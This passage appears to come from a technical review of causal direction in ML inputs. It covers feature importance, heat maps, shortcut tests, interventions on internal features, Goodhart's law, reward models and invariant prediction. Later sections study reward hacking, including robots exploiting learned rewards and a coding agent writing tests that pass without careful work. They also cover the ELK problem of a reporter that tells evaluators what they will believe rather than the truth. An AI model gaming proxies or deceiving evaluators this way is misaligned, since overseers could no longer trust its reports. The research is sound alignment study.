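One remedy is to predict the input from the other inputs and shuffle only the prediction errors. A thermometer reading, for example, then stays roughly consistent with the weather. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce impossible values, so they transform each input to follow a bell curve before shuffling and reverse the transformation afterwards. They prove that this preserves the original distribution if the inputs are related by a Gaussian copula.

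However, restricted shuffling measures how much information the input adds to the others, which differs from how much the trained model relies on it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that removing the input and retraining the model measures the same thing as restricted shuffling. The table shows the rise in mean squared error for each test in the three-variable example.

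| Test | Z (thermometer) | X (weather) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle freely | 2.88 | 0.08 |
| Shuffle only what the other input does not predict | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| Remove the input and retrain | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The second row is exactly twice the third (before rounding), so the two tests carry the same information.

The difference matters most when inputs are near-copies. Suppose a thermometer shows the same reading in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model gives each display a weight of 0.4 after both are converted to one scale. Restricted shuffling gives each display an importance of zero, because the other display predicts it perfectly. Free shuffling gives each an importance of 0.72. Shuffling both together, so that they still agree, gives 2.88, which is the model's full reliance on the thermometer. Developers who suspect a backward input should therefore look for its near-copies and shuffle the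 whole group together.

### Importance scores and heat maps

Shuffling is one of many ways to score inputs. Some methods use the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, and others divide a single prediction into contributions from each input. For images, developers often display the scores as a heat map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that most of them measure associations. It adds that the assumptions needed to interpret the results causally are rarely stated and are met even less often.

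The three-variable example shows why no such score can reveal causal direction. If the thermometer heated the room instead, the data would be exactly the same, and so would the trained model. Any score that depends only on the model and the data would therefore also be the same, although Z causes Y in one case and not in the other.

Heat maps may not even show which inputs a model has learned to use as clues. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs, in three versions:

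- Confounded: a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: it appeared on half of each.
- No watermark: it never appeared in training.

The networks trained on the confounded pictures had an AUROC of 0.92 on new pictures of the same kind, but only 0.79 on balanced pictures, where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both kinds. So only the networks trained on the confounded pictures had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut.

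The researchers then applied five popular heat-map methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. The watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while training on the confounded rather than the balanced set explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received even more importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

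Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much something stands out in the picture. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. They also retrained the networks on pictures stored with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. Accuracy was about the same, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present.

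A heat map can be right to give the watermark a high score, because the network may use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, much as a model can use a voltmeter to correct a thermometer. But a developer looking for shortcuts needs to know whether the network uses the watermark this way or to predict the label, and comparing accuracy on two test sets distinguished these uses far better than the heat maps did. The study used one standard type of image network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations may do better. Better settings still would not show whether an input is a cause or an effect of what the model predicts, because, as Clark and colleagues note, a model can exploit causes, effects and confounded inputs equally well.

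### Realistic edits and conflicting cases

Editing an input is more informative than a heat map, but the edit has to cover the whole feature being tested. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that changing one background pixel of a photograph usually has no effect on a classifier, while changing the whole background or the lighting may change its answer completely. Testing pixels one at a time would therefore miss the classifier's reliance on the background or lighting.

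A correlation between the model's output and such a feature doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. In Sani and colleagues' example, a disease produces several signs, only some of which influence the model's output through the image. The output still correlates with the other signs because the disease affects both. For instance, a model that detects a collapsed lung from the lung's edge will give higher scores to patients with drains even if it ignores the drains.

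An alternative that takes little work is to score the model only on cases where the suspect input and the target disagree. In the driving example from the previous section, these are the 100 frames in which the brake lamp does not match what the driver is doing. A model that copies the lamp is wrong in all of them. These cases are real, so none of them is impossible, but they may be unusual in other ways. For example, the collapse may be smaller in collapsed lungs without drains than in those with drains, and harder for any model to detect.

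Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by comparing a case with an edited copy of itself. To test whether the model relies on drains, we could paint the drain out of an X-ray and see whether the model's score falls. The collapsed lung is the same size in both pictures. However, the edit could also leave a smudge that the model responds to, cover part of the lung's edge, or change something else.

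### UNMASK: testing shortcuts in text classifiers

Text is easier to edit than X-rays, and language models can now do the editing. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine conflicting cases and counterfactual pairs in an automated procedure:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each one as a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
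2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A screening test looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The pattern passes if the classifier wrongly gives the associated label more often than it does without the pattern.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
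5. The pattern counts as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

The main test used MultiNLI, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The filter selected ten of 625 proposed patterns. All ten passed the screening for both classifiers, the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. The edits confirmed nine for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so screening with conflicting cases alone would have overstated how many patterns RoBERTa relied on.

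Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points, and removing negation words such as "never" lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. The negation words are partly an effect of the label, because annotators wrote the sentences to fit the label. UNMASK finds that classifiers rely on these words.

The pattern most strongly associated with a label was "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the edits did not confirm that either classifier used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not lead to reliance. The conclusion is plausible, but this pattern is weak support for it, because the test had only 27 pairs and the average fall of 7.4 points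 was almost as large as for negation words, which were tested on 421 pairs. Three other patterns provide better evidence, because the same edited sentences affected BERT but had no significant effect on RoBERTa.

Imperfect edits can also make reliance look stronger than it is. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 edited texts kept the correct label, but only 45 of 50 did for MultiNLI. If a tenth of the edits completely changed the right answer, even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by 10 percentage points on average. The five failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely", so the real distortion is probably smaller. When a text contained several patterns, the procedure usually removed them together, which can also inflate the measured effect of each one.

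Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on film reviews, where words such as "superb" predict a positive label. None of the 13 word patterns they could test in two datasets had a significant effect. This shows only that the classifier did not depend on those particular words. It may still have relied on the reviewers' choice of words, which is an effect of their opinions, because the edits had to keep the review positive. Once "superb" was removed, other words or phrases still had to express the positive opinion.

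The confirmed patterns can help repair a classifier. On a collection of online comments, the researchers used them to build balanced groups of examples, then retrained the last layer of BERT on those groups. Its accuracy at detecting toxic comments rose from 59% to 72% in the group where it did worst. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. But the same repair did not help on MultiNLI, where a different method worked best. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as a writer's style.

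### Changing features inside a network

When the suspect input is hard to edit, or nobody knows which property of it the model uses, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A learned feature, in the broad sense described in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is any meaningful information that they can extract from those numbers. For example, a network that reads sentences may have a feature for whether the subject is singular or plural. A feature is often a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations.

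A network may not use a feature even if we can read it. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature as the network runs and see whether the output changes. They can set the feature to zero (ablation), add to it (steering), or replace it with its value for another input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the last method as an interchange intervention. For example, if we replace the "singular" value in a sentence about a key with the "plural" value from a sentence about keys, a network that uses the feature should switch from "is" to "are".

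These experiments need controls. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. This rewriting is imperfect, so it can change the model's output by itself. The paper therefore compares each edit with a control run, similar to a sham intervention, in which the autoencoder rewrites the activations but changes no feature.

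Testing parts of the input one at a time can also miss effects. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, removing only one may not change the answer. A complete test would cover every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n parts, or more than a million for 20.

### Parasite features

An intervention on a supposed feature inside a network can succeed even when the network does not use that feature. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with distributed alignment search. In this method, a researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using. A training procedure then searches for a feature whose value can be replaced with its value from another input to change the output as the algorithm predicts.

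Their first task uses a rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent language model should not follow this rule, but the search found a feature in the language model Pythia-1b that seemed to. When the researchers replaced the feature's value for a sentence about a man with its value for a sentence about a woman, the model shifted towards a plural verb.

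For example, suppose a simplified network has two internal numbers, g and v. g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. v alone determines the verb, which is singular if v is negative and plural if it is positive. Both sentences have a singular subject, so v is −1 in each. The search can construct an intervention that measures the difference in g between the two sentences and adds it to both g and v. From the sentence about a man to the one about a woman, g increases by 2, so the intervention raises v from −1 to +1 and the verb becomes plural. If both sentences are about men, the difference is zero and the verb stays the same.

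Gender appears to control the verb, but the intervention passes the information from g to v; the network never does. The training procedure has optimized the intervention to produce this side effect because it gives the expected result. Sutter and colleagues call the combination of g and v a parasite feature. They prove that one exists whenever a network has one direction that separates the inputs clearly enough and another that steers the output, even if the two are unrelated.

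The second task is more worrying, because the proposed algorithm was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Other researchers had suggested that a language model might have a feature that represents this carry. If so, replacing the feature's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The search found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that behaved this way.

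Two checks suggest that this feature is a parasite too. When the researchers removed the two directions the search had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They also searched for features that would change the answer by other amounts when the carry changed. The search succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9, although no sensible method of addition would add 7, for example, when it carries.

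The first check is not conclusive. Removing random pairs of directions left accuracy at 99.12% on average (±0.13 points), so the directions the search found may have contributed slightly. Networks can also compensate for a missing part, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Even if this feature is a parasite, the model may still represent carrying in some other way.

The problem gets worse as the search becomes more flexible. In both tasks, a simple search that could only rotate the activations did worse than one that could also stretch and mix two directions. But simple searches are not always safe. In GPT-2 Medium, the simple search found the false gender rule about as well as the flexible one, and Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasites under stricter conditions.

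A successful intervention on an internal feature is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses it. Researchers can also check whether removing the feature harms performance, and whether the same search can "find" a rule that makes no sense. Where possible, they should edit the input as well. The test sentences about men and women all had singular subjects, and Pythia-1b favoured singular verbs for both, so changing "man" to "woman" is enough to show that the rule is false. If a feature for chest drains seems to control a model's diagnosis, editing the drains out of the image should also change the diagnosis.

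## Optimising a measure that is an effect of the goal

Developers often use a model's output as a score and let a second system act to raise it. If the score depends on an input that is an effect of the target, the second system may be able to raise the score by changing that input without changing the target.

For example, suppose a controller has to keep a room warm, and its reward is the estimate 0.2X + 0.8Z, where X is the weather and Z is the thermometer reading. Each extra degree on the thermometer raises the reward by 0.8, whether the controller heats the whole room or only the thermometer. Suppose also that the controller has a budget of 30 units, and that raising the reading by one degree takes 10 units with the room heater but only 1 unit if it warms the thermometer directly. Spending the budget on the heater adds 2.4 to the reward, while spending it on the thermometer adds 24,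 so a controller that maximises its reward will leave the heater off.

The same controller would work properly if it could control only the heater. An ordinary thermostat works this way, even though it responds to an effect of the room temperature. Optimising an effect of the goal is therefore safe as long as the system has no practical way to change that effect except by changing the goal. A more capable system is more likely to find another way.

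### Causes, effects and siblings

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, expand an earlier list by Garrabrant and distinguish four reasons why optimising a proxy measure can fail to advance the goal. These are noise, extreme values, the optimiser's own interventions, and the actions of other agents. They call the failure that comes from interventions causal Goodhart. If a proxy does not cause the goal, changing the proxy may not change the goal.

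The table applies this to the three-variable example, with the room temperature Y as the goal. It adds the temperature of a neighbour's room, which equals X + noise of variance 1. This is a sibling of Y, meaning a variable that shares a cause with it. Each number is the average of Y.

| Proxy | Relation to the goal | Choose a case where the proxy is 3 | Set the proxy to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Cause | 3 | 3 |
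| Thermometer reading | Effect | 2.67 | 0 |
| Neighbour's room | Sibling | 1.5 | 0 |

Acting on a cause of the goal changes the goal, but the action can also alter the relationship it depends on. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind and make the model wrong.

When a measure is an effect of the goal, an action that raises the measure may or may not advance the goal, depending on where it acts in the causal chain. Heating a room acts on the goal, the room's temperature, so the thermometer reading rises too. A teacher who changes students' grades acts directly on the measure, so the grades rise but the students learn nothing more. An action can also affect a step between the goal and the measure, as when someone warms the thermometer to get a higher entry in the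 logbook.

Changing a sibling, a measure that shares a cause with the goal, does not affect the goal, but changing the common cause affects both. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, students take two tests, and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. Scores may rise on both tests, but they will probably correlate less than before, because students no longer differ as much in the skill that both tests depend on. The proxy is then a less useful guide to further improvements.

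In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude from a more formal analysis that learning from data without regard to their causal structure can leave a proxy misaligned with the goal, both under confounding and under two other causal structures.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example in which an AI coding agent is told to add unit tests, small programs that check whether other code works. Well-tested code tends to be correct, but an agent can write passing tests without doing the careful work that usually produces them. The paper calls tests a symptom of good code, though strictly they are a sibling of correctness here, since careful work produces both. Tests can also be a cause of correctness if the agent runs them and fixes the bugs they reveal.

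### Noise and extreme values

Choosing among existing cases can also disappoint, but because of noise rather than causal direction. Suppose 1,000 rooms in different places each have their own weather and thermometer, and we pick the room with the highest reading. On average, that reading will be about 4.9 but the room's temperature only about 4.3, because the highest reading tends to come from a thermometer that reads too high. The choice is still good, since the warmest of the 1,000 rooms averages only about 4.6.

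Larger errors can make the choice worthless. If ten of the 1,000 thermometers are broken and show random values between −20 and 20, the highest reading almost always comes from a broken one, and its room is no warmer than average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on when this happens. Optimisation remains useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, it becomes useless and then harmful.

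A proxy can also follow the goal within the usual range but diverge from it outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when winds exceed their design limits.

None of these failures requires anyone to intervene. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), for example, models optimisation as selecting cases where the proxy exceeds a rising threshold, so its results have little bearing on what happens when someone sets the proxy. Xu and Zhang's do-see test can distinguish a causal failure from the others. If the goal is better when the proxy reaches a value by itself than when someone sets it to that value, the intervention has changed the proxy without a matching improvement in the goal.

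### Reward models learned from preferences

Developers of language models often optimise a learned score. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where r is the score. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores.

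Answer length is a well-known problem for reward models. Thorough answers tend to be long, so length is partly an effect of quality, but padding a poor answer does not improve it. The reward model, however, predicts the rater's choice, which comes after the answer. If length does not sway raters, it is a confounded input, because quality affects both the length and the choice. If length does sway them, it causes the choice without causing quality. A reward model that rewards length is then predicting the raters correctly, so predicting their choices better won't solve the problem.

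Fokoué simulates a case in which preference depends only on an answer's content, not its length. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both content and length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measurement of the content. Suppose that engagement and all the noise terms have variance 1, and that the preference is twice the content plus noise. The best predictor then has a weight of 1.2 on the measured content and 0.4 on the length, so padding an answer by 5 units raises its reward by 2. If the content were measured perfectly, the weight on length would be zero. Fokoué removes this weight by statistically adjusting for length. This is correct in the simulation because length has no effect on preference, but with real raters one would first have to establish that.

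In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a system optimises a learned reward. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, and generated the preferences from that reward instead of asking people. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

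| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the robot that did worse. In the reaching task, it was 45.0 for the robot that mostly failed and 3.4 for the one that mostly succeeded. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked, and the problem was the reward.

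The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed has no effect on the true reward in this task, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the robot could get a large learned reward by spinning very fast. When the researchers removed all the inputs that did not affect the true reward, performance improved drastically.

Removing such inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its mistake involved a genuine cause. In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned that a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth was better, when it should have ignored the sign. The robot could then increase its reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This failure occurred at extreme values, as did the spinning in part, since the robot reached speeds absent from the reward model's training data.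 The study is therefore strong evidence that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not predict the result of optimisation, but weaker evidence about causal direction.

Leaving causes out of the reward model's inputs also did harm. When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising a robot for straying from the situations in the reward model's training data, but this made performance even worse.

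### Causally robust reward models

Later work tries to stop reward models from relying on inputs such as length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Crome, which adds training data. Crome prompts a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

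A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so training on these pairs alone could teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. Crome therefore also includes pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model learns to ignore any remaining differences between them.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a version of Crome built on the language model Gemma-2-9B picked the better answer 87.8% of the time. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing, still lowered Crome's accuracy by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

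The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that misleading attributes are not effects of the genuine qualities. Length that results from thoroughness breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover the inputs that matter most here. The experiments also tested Crome only by using it to pick the best of several answers that a language model had already written. With 32 answers to pick from, a judge preferred Crome's pick in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. These results do not show what a language model would learn to write if it were trained to get high Crome scores.

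Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did run that test in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second predictor estimates the preference from the other part, and training adjusts the split so that this predictor fails. The table shows results on mathematics problems, where the language model's accuracy was 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

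| Reward model | Accuracy on preferences | Language model's accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM, an earlier method, predicted preferences almost as well as the standard reward model, but optimising it made the language model much worse. CausalRM gave the best result, 1.5 points above GoalRM.

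Yang and colleagues also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training dialogues. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training on the altered dialogues instead of clean ones lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

It is unclear why the split should have this effect. The procedure pushes everything that predicts preferences, including misleading phrases, into the part that determines the reward. Limiting how much information that part can hold may help exclude weak clues, but nothing in the procedure identifies causes, so a surrogate input that predicted preferences very well would probably remain there.

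Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, deliberately use an effect to train a reward model. An answer is an effect of the question, so they train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer is off-topic, and they use this error as an extra training signal for the reward model. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

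The decoder ranked an original answer above a version with added stylistic flourishes 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than chance at telling the answers raters preferred from those they rejected, so it measures relevance rather than quality. Refusals of harmful requests can also look off-topic, and the researchers switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the raters' choice. The reconstruction error is also a proxy that a language model could exploit, perhaps by restating the question in its answer.

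### Reading the diamond or the video

When people judge a plan by what they expect to see, their judgement depends on an effect of what they care about. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. But the video is an effect of where the diamond is, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can score as well as one that protects it.

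Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A direct translator reads the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator reads the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

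Their answers differ only when the video would mislead people, and people cannot provide correct labels for such cases.

One proposal is to penalise the reporter for reading "downstream" variables. If the predictor works through events in order, it computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the video. The penalty therefore grows with the computation used to produce the values the reporter reads. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, prevents it from reading only the raw inputs and repeating the predictor's work.

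Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The human simulator needs the rest of the video, because a viewer would learn of the theft only from the rip. The direct translator therefore receives a smaller penalty.

The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first, so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor then works in this order:

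1. It computes the tampering, which settles what people will believe.
2. It computes the theft, which settles what is true.
3. It computes the video.

A bad reporter can answer that the diamond is safe after the first step, without reading the video. It then incurs a smaller penalty than a direct translator, which has to wait for the second step. Such a reporter says "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. In training, the two always agree, so if this shortcut ever saves computation there, the bad reporter incurs a smaller penalty than the direct translator.

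In a causal graph, tampering with the camera is an intervention on the video, which removes the arrow from the diamond to the video. What people will believe then no longer depends on the diamond, so the predictor can compute it before the diamond's state. The order of computation is therefore a reliable guide only when nobody tampers, but the reporter is meant to reveal tampering.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes several variants of this penalty. Some entrants suggested penalising the number of variables a reporter reads. Others suggested training another model to reconstruct the video from those variables, and penalising the reporter if that model succeeds. Similar counterexamples defeat both, because working out what people will believe sometimes takes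 fewer variables than working out what is true. Fixing in advance which variables the reporter may read doesn't work either, because the predictor may not store a given kind of fact in a predictable place.

Abram Demski proposed an experiment on the predictor instead. The developers make the smallest change to its internal state that changes one of the reporter's answers, for example from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They then rerun the later computation and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of editing. If it finds an edit, it treats it as a code for a hypothetical situation and gives the answers a person imagining that situation would give. The smallest change then writes the code and leaves the representation of the diamond unchanged. As with parasite features,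 the intervention produces the expected result by a route the network does not normally use.

These counterexamples are imagined worst cases. They show that the penalties cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often the penalties would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so they rejected any method with a single plausible failure. They still thought that penalties on computation gave the direct translator a meaningful advantage.

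### An impossibility result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what developers can achieve by rewarding answers. It defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable given what it observes. An evaluator, either a person or a program, rewards answers that match its own best guess. An evaluation simulator always gives the evaluator's best guess, even when it considers a different answer more probable. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

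The theorems concern "robustly capable" systems, which earn the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. There are two main results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator and is therefore dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds if training has no preference among systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

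In the paper's example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. Suppose every label in the training data is right, but the engineer would miss subtle bugs in code written to deceive. A system that reports whether the code is correct and a second system that reports what the engineer would say earn the same reward in training and differ only on the deceptive code. The engineer's opinion is normally an effect of whether the code is correct, and the second system predicts that effect instead of its cause.

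The proofs assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. They cover only questions about the value of a variable. The theorem about predictable mistakes also needs assumptions from earlier work by Richens and Everitt, and it holds for almost all environments. The best answer must depend on the state of the environment, and the answer must not influence anything else that affects the reward. The theorem therefore does not cover a system whose answers change the evidence that the evaluator sees.

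The result for a perfect evaluator is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may produce a simulator, and gives no probability. Its main condition, that training does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, is also unlikely to hold exactly, since neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. That tendency could favour honesty or simulation, depending on which is simpler to learn. Developers can also influence which system training favours by examining the system's internal computation, as the penalty on downstream variables does. The theorem does not rule out such methods, but the example of the robber who tampers first shows that favouring early computation can lead to the simulator.

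## When an effect is a good input to use

Doctors routinely reason from effects to causes. A cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray are effects of pneumonia. A diagnostic model without such inputs would avoid the failures described so far, but it would miss most of the evidence and have to guess from the patient's age and history. A symptom is a good input as long as the disease keeps producing it in the same way.

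### How much change a backward input can withstand

In the three-variable example, the best predictor of the room temperature, 0.2X + 0.8Z, has a mean squared error of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the weather X alone. Suppose the thermometer wears out, so that the variance of its noise rises from 0.25 to v, and nobody retrains the model. The error becomes

0.04 + 0.64v,

which reaches 1.0 at v = 1.5. The weather-only model therefore wins only if the thermometer's noise variance grows to more than six times its training value. Even then, retraining is better than dropping the thermometer. At v = 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 on the weather and 0.4 on the thermometer, and the error is 0.6. In general, the retrained model's error is v / (1 + v), which stays below 1.0 however noisy the thermometer becomes.

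Other things can change too. The table shows the mean squared errors when nobody retrains either model.

| Change after training | Weather only | Weather and thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The weather becomes 3 degrees warmer | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A new heater warms the room by 3 degrees | 10.00 | 0.56 |
| The thermometer's noise variance rises to 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| The thermometer reads 3 degrees too high | 1.00 | 5.96 |

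As before, including the thermometer reading makes the model's predictions worse only if the thermometer changes, and it helps keep them accurate if the room changes. A constant error of about 1.1 degrees in the reading is enough to cancel the advantage of including it.

### The case for using only causes

The argument for causes-only models concerns the worst case. If each variable has its own mechanism, disturbing one variable doesn't change the mechanisms of the others, so the equation that produces the target from its direct causes still holds as long as nobody interferes with the target itself.

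For example, take any model of the form aX + wZ, and suppose that someone can set the weather to any value x and the thermometer to any value z. The room temperature is then x plus its usual noise, and the model's mean squared error is

1 + ((1 − a)x − wz)².

For every choice of a and w except a = 1 and w = 0, some choice of x and z makes this error arbitrarily large. The exception is the weather-only model. Its error is always 1.0, so it has the smallest worst-case error.

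*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) explains that the general result assumes the inputs include all the direct causes of the target and the target's own mechanism stays the same. The new heater breaks the second assumption. Real causes can also work differently in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

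The result also allows arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs. If the actual changes are mild, another model can have a much lower error than the causes-only model, as in the thermometer example.

### Finding stable inputs by comparing environments

Developers rarely know the causes of their target. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, looks for them by comparing environments, meaning sources of data that differ in some way, such as hospitals or years. It assumes that the target's own mechanism is the same in all of them, and works as follows:

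1. Collect labelled data from several environments.
2. For every possible set of inputs, test whether the target depends on that set in the same way in every environment.
3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Output only the inputs that appear in all of those sets.

If the data include all the direct causes, the set of those causes passes. An input that appears in every passing set must therefore be a direct cause. The table shows the method applied to two environments in the three-variable example.

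| Set of inputs | Environments differ in how variable the weather is | Environments differ in the thermometer's noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Passes |
| Weather | Passes | Passes |
| Thermometer | Fails | Fails |
| Both | Passes | Fails |
| **Output** | **Weather** | **Nothing** |

When only the thermometer differs, the room temperature has the same distribution in both environments. The empty set then passes, so no input appears in every passing set and the output is empty. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that this often happens in practice, for instance because the environments are too similar or because the target shares a hidden cause with an input.

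Testing every set also becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, avoids this by training a model in two parts. One part turns the inputs into features, and a final predictor turns the features into an output. In outline, training repeats these steps:

1. Compute the features for examples from every environment.
2. Apply the same final predictor in all environments and add up the losses.
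3. Check whether a different final predictor would do better in any single environment, and add a penalty if so.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the losses and the penalty.

Suppose the thermometer's noise variance is 0.25 in one environment and 4 in another, and the model's only feature is 0.2X + 0.8Z. The best final predictor multiplies this feature by 1 in the first environment but by 0.43 in the second, so the model is penalized. If the feature is the weather alone, the best multiplier is 1 in both. A strong enough penalty therefore makes the model stop using the thermometer.

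But if the two environments differ only in their weather, 0.2X + 0.8Z is the best predictor in both. Training then doesn't penalise the model for using the thermometer, and the model will fail if the thermometer later changes. Kostin and colleagues construct a similar case with two causes and two symptoms of a disease, where the training populations differ only in one cause. Invariant risk minimisation gives the same model as ordinary training, and its error grows without limit as one of the symptoms shifts. Invariant causal prediction finds only the cause that varied, and a model that uses this cause alone fails when the other cause shifts.

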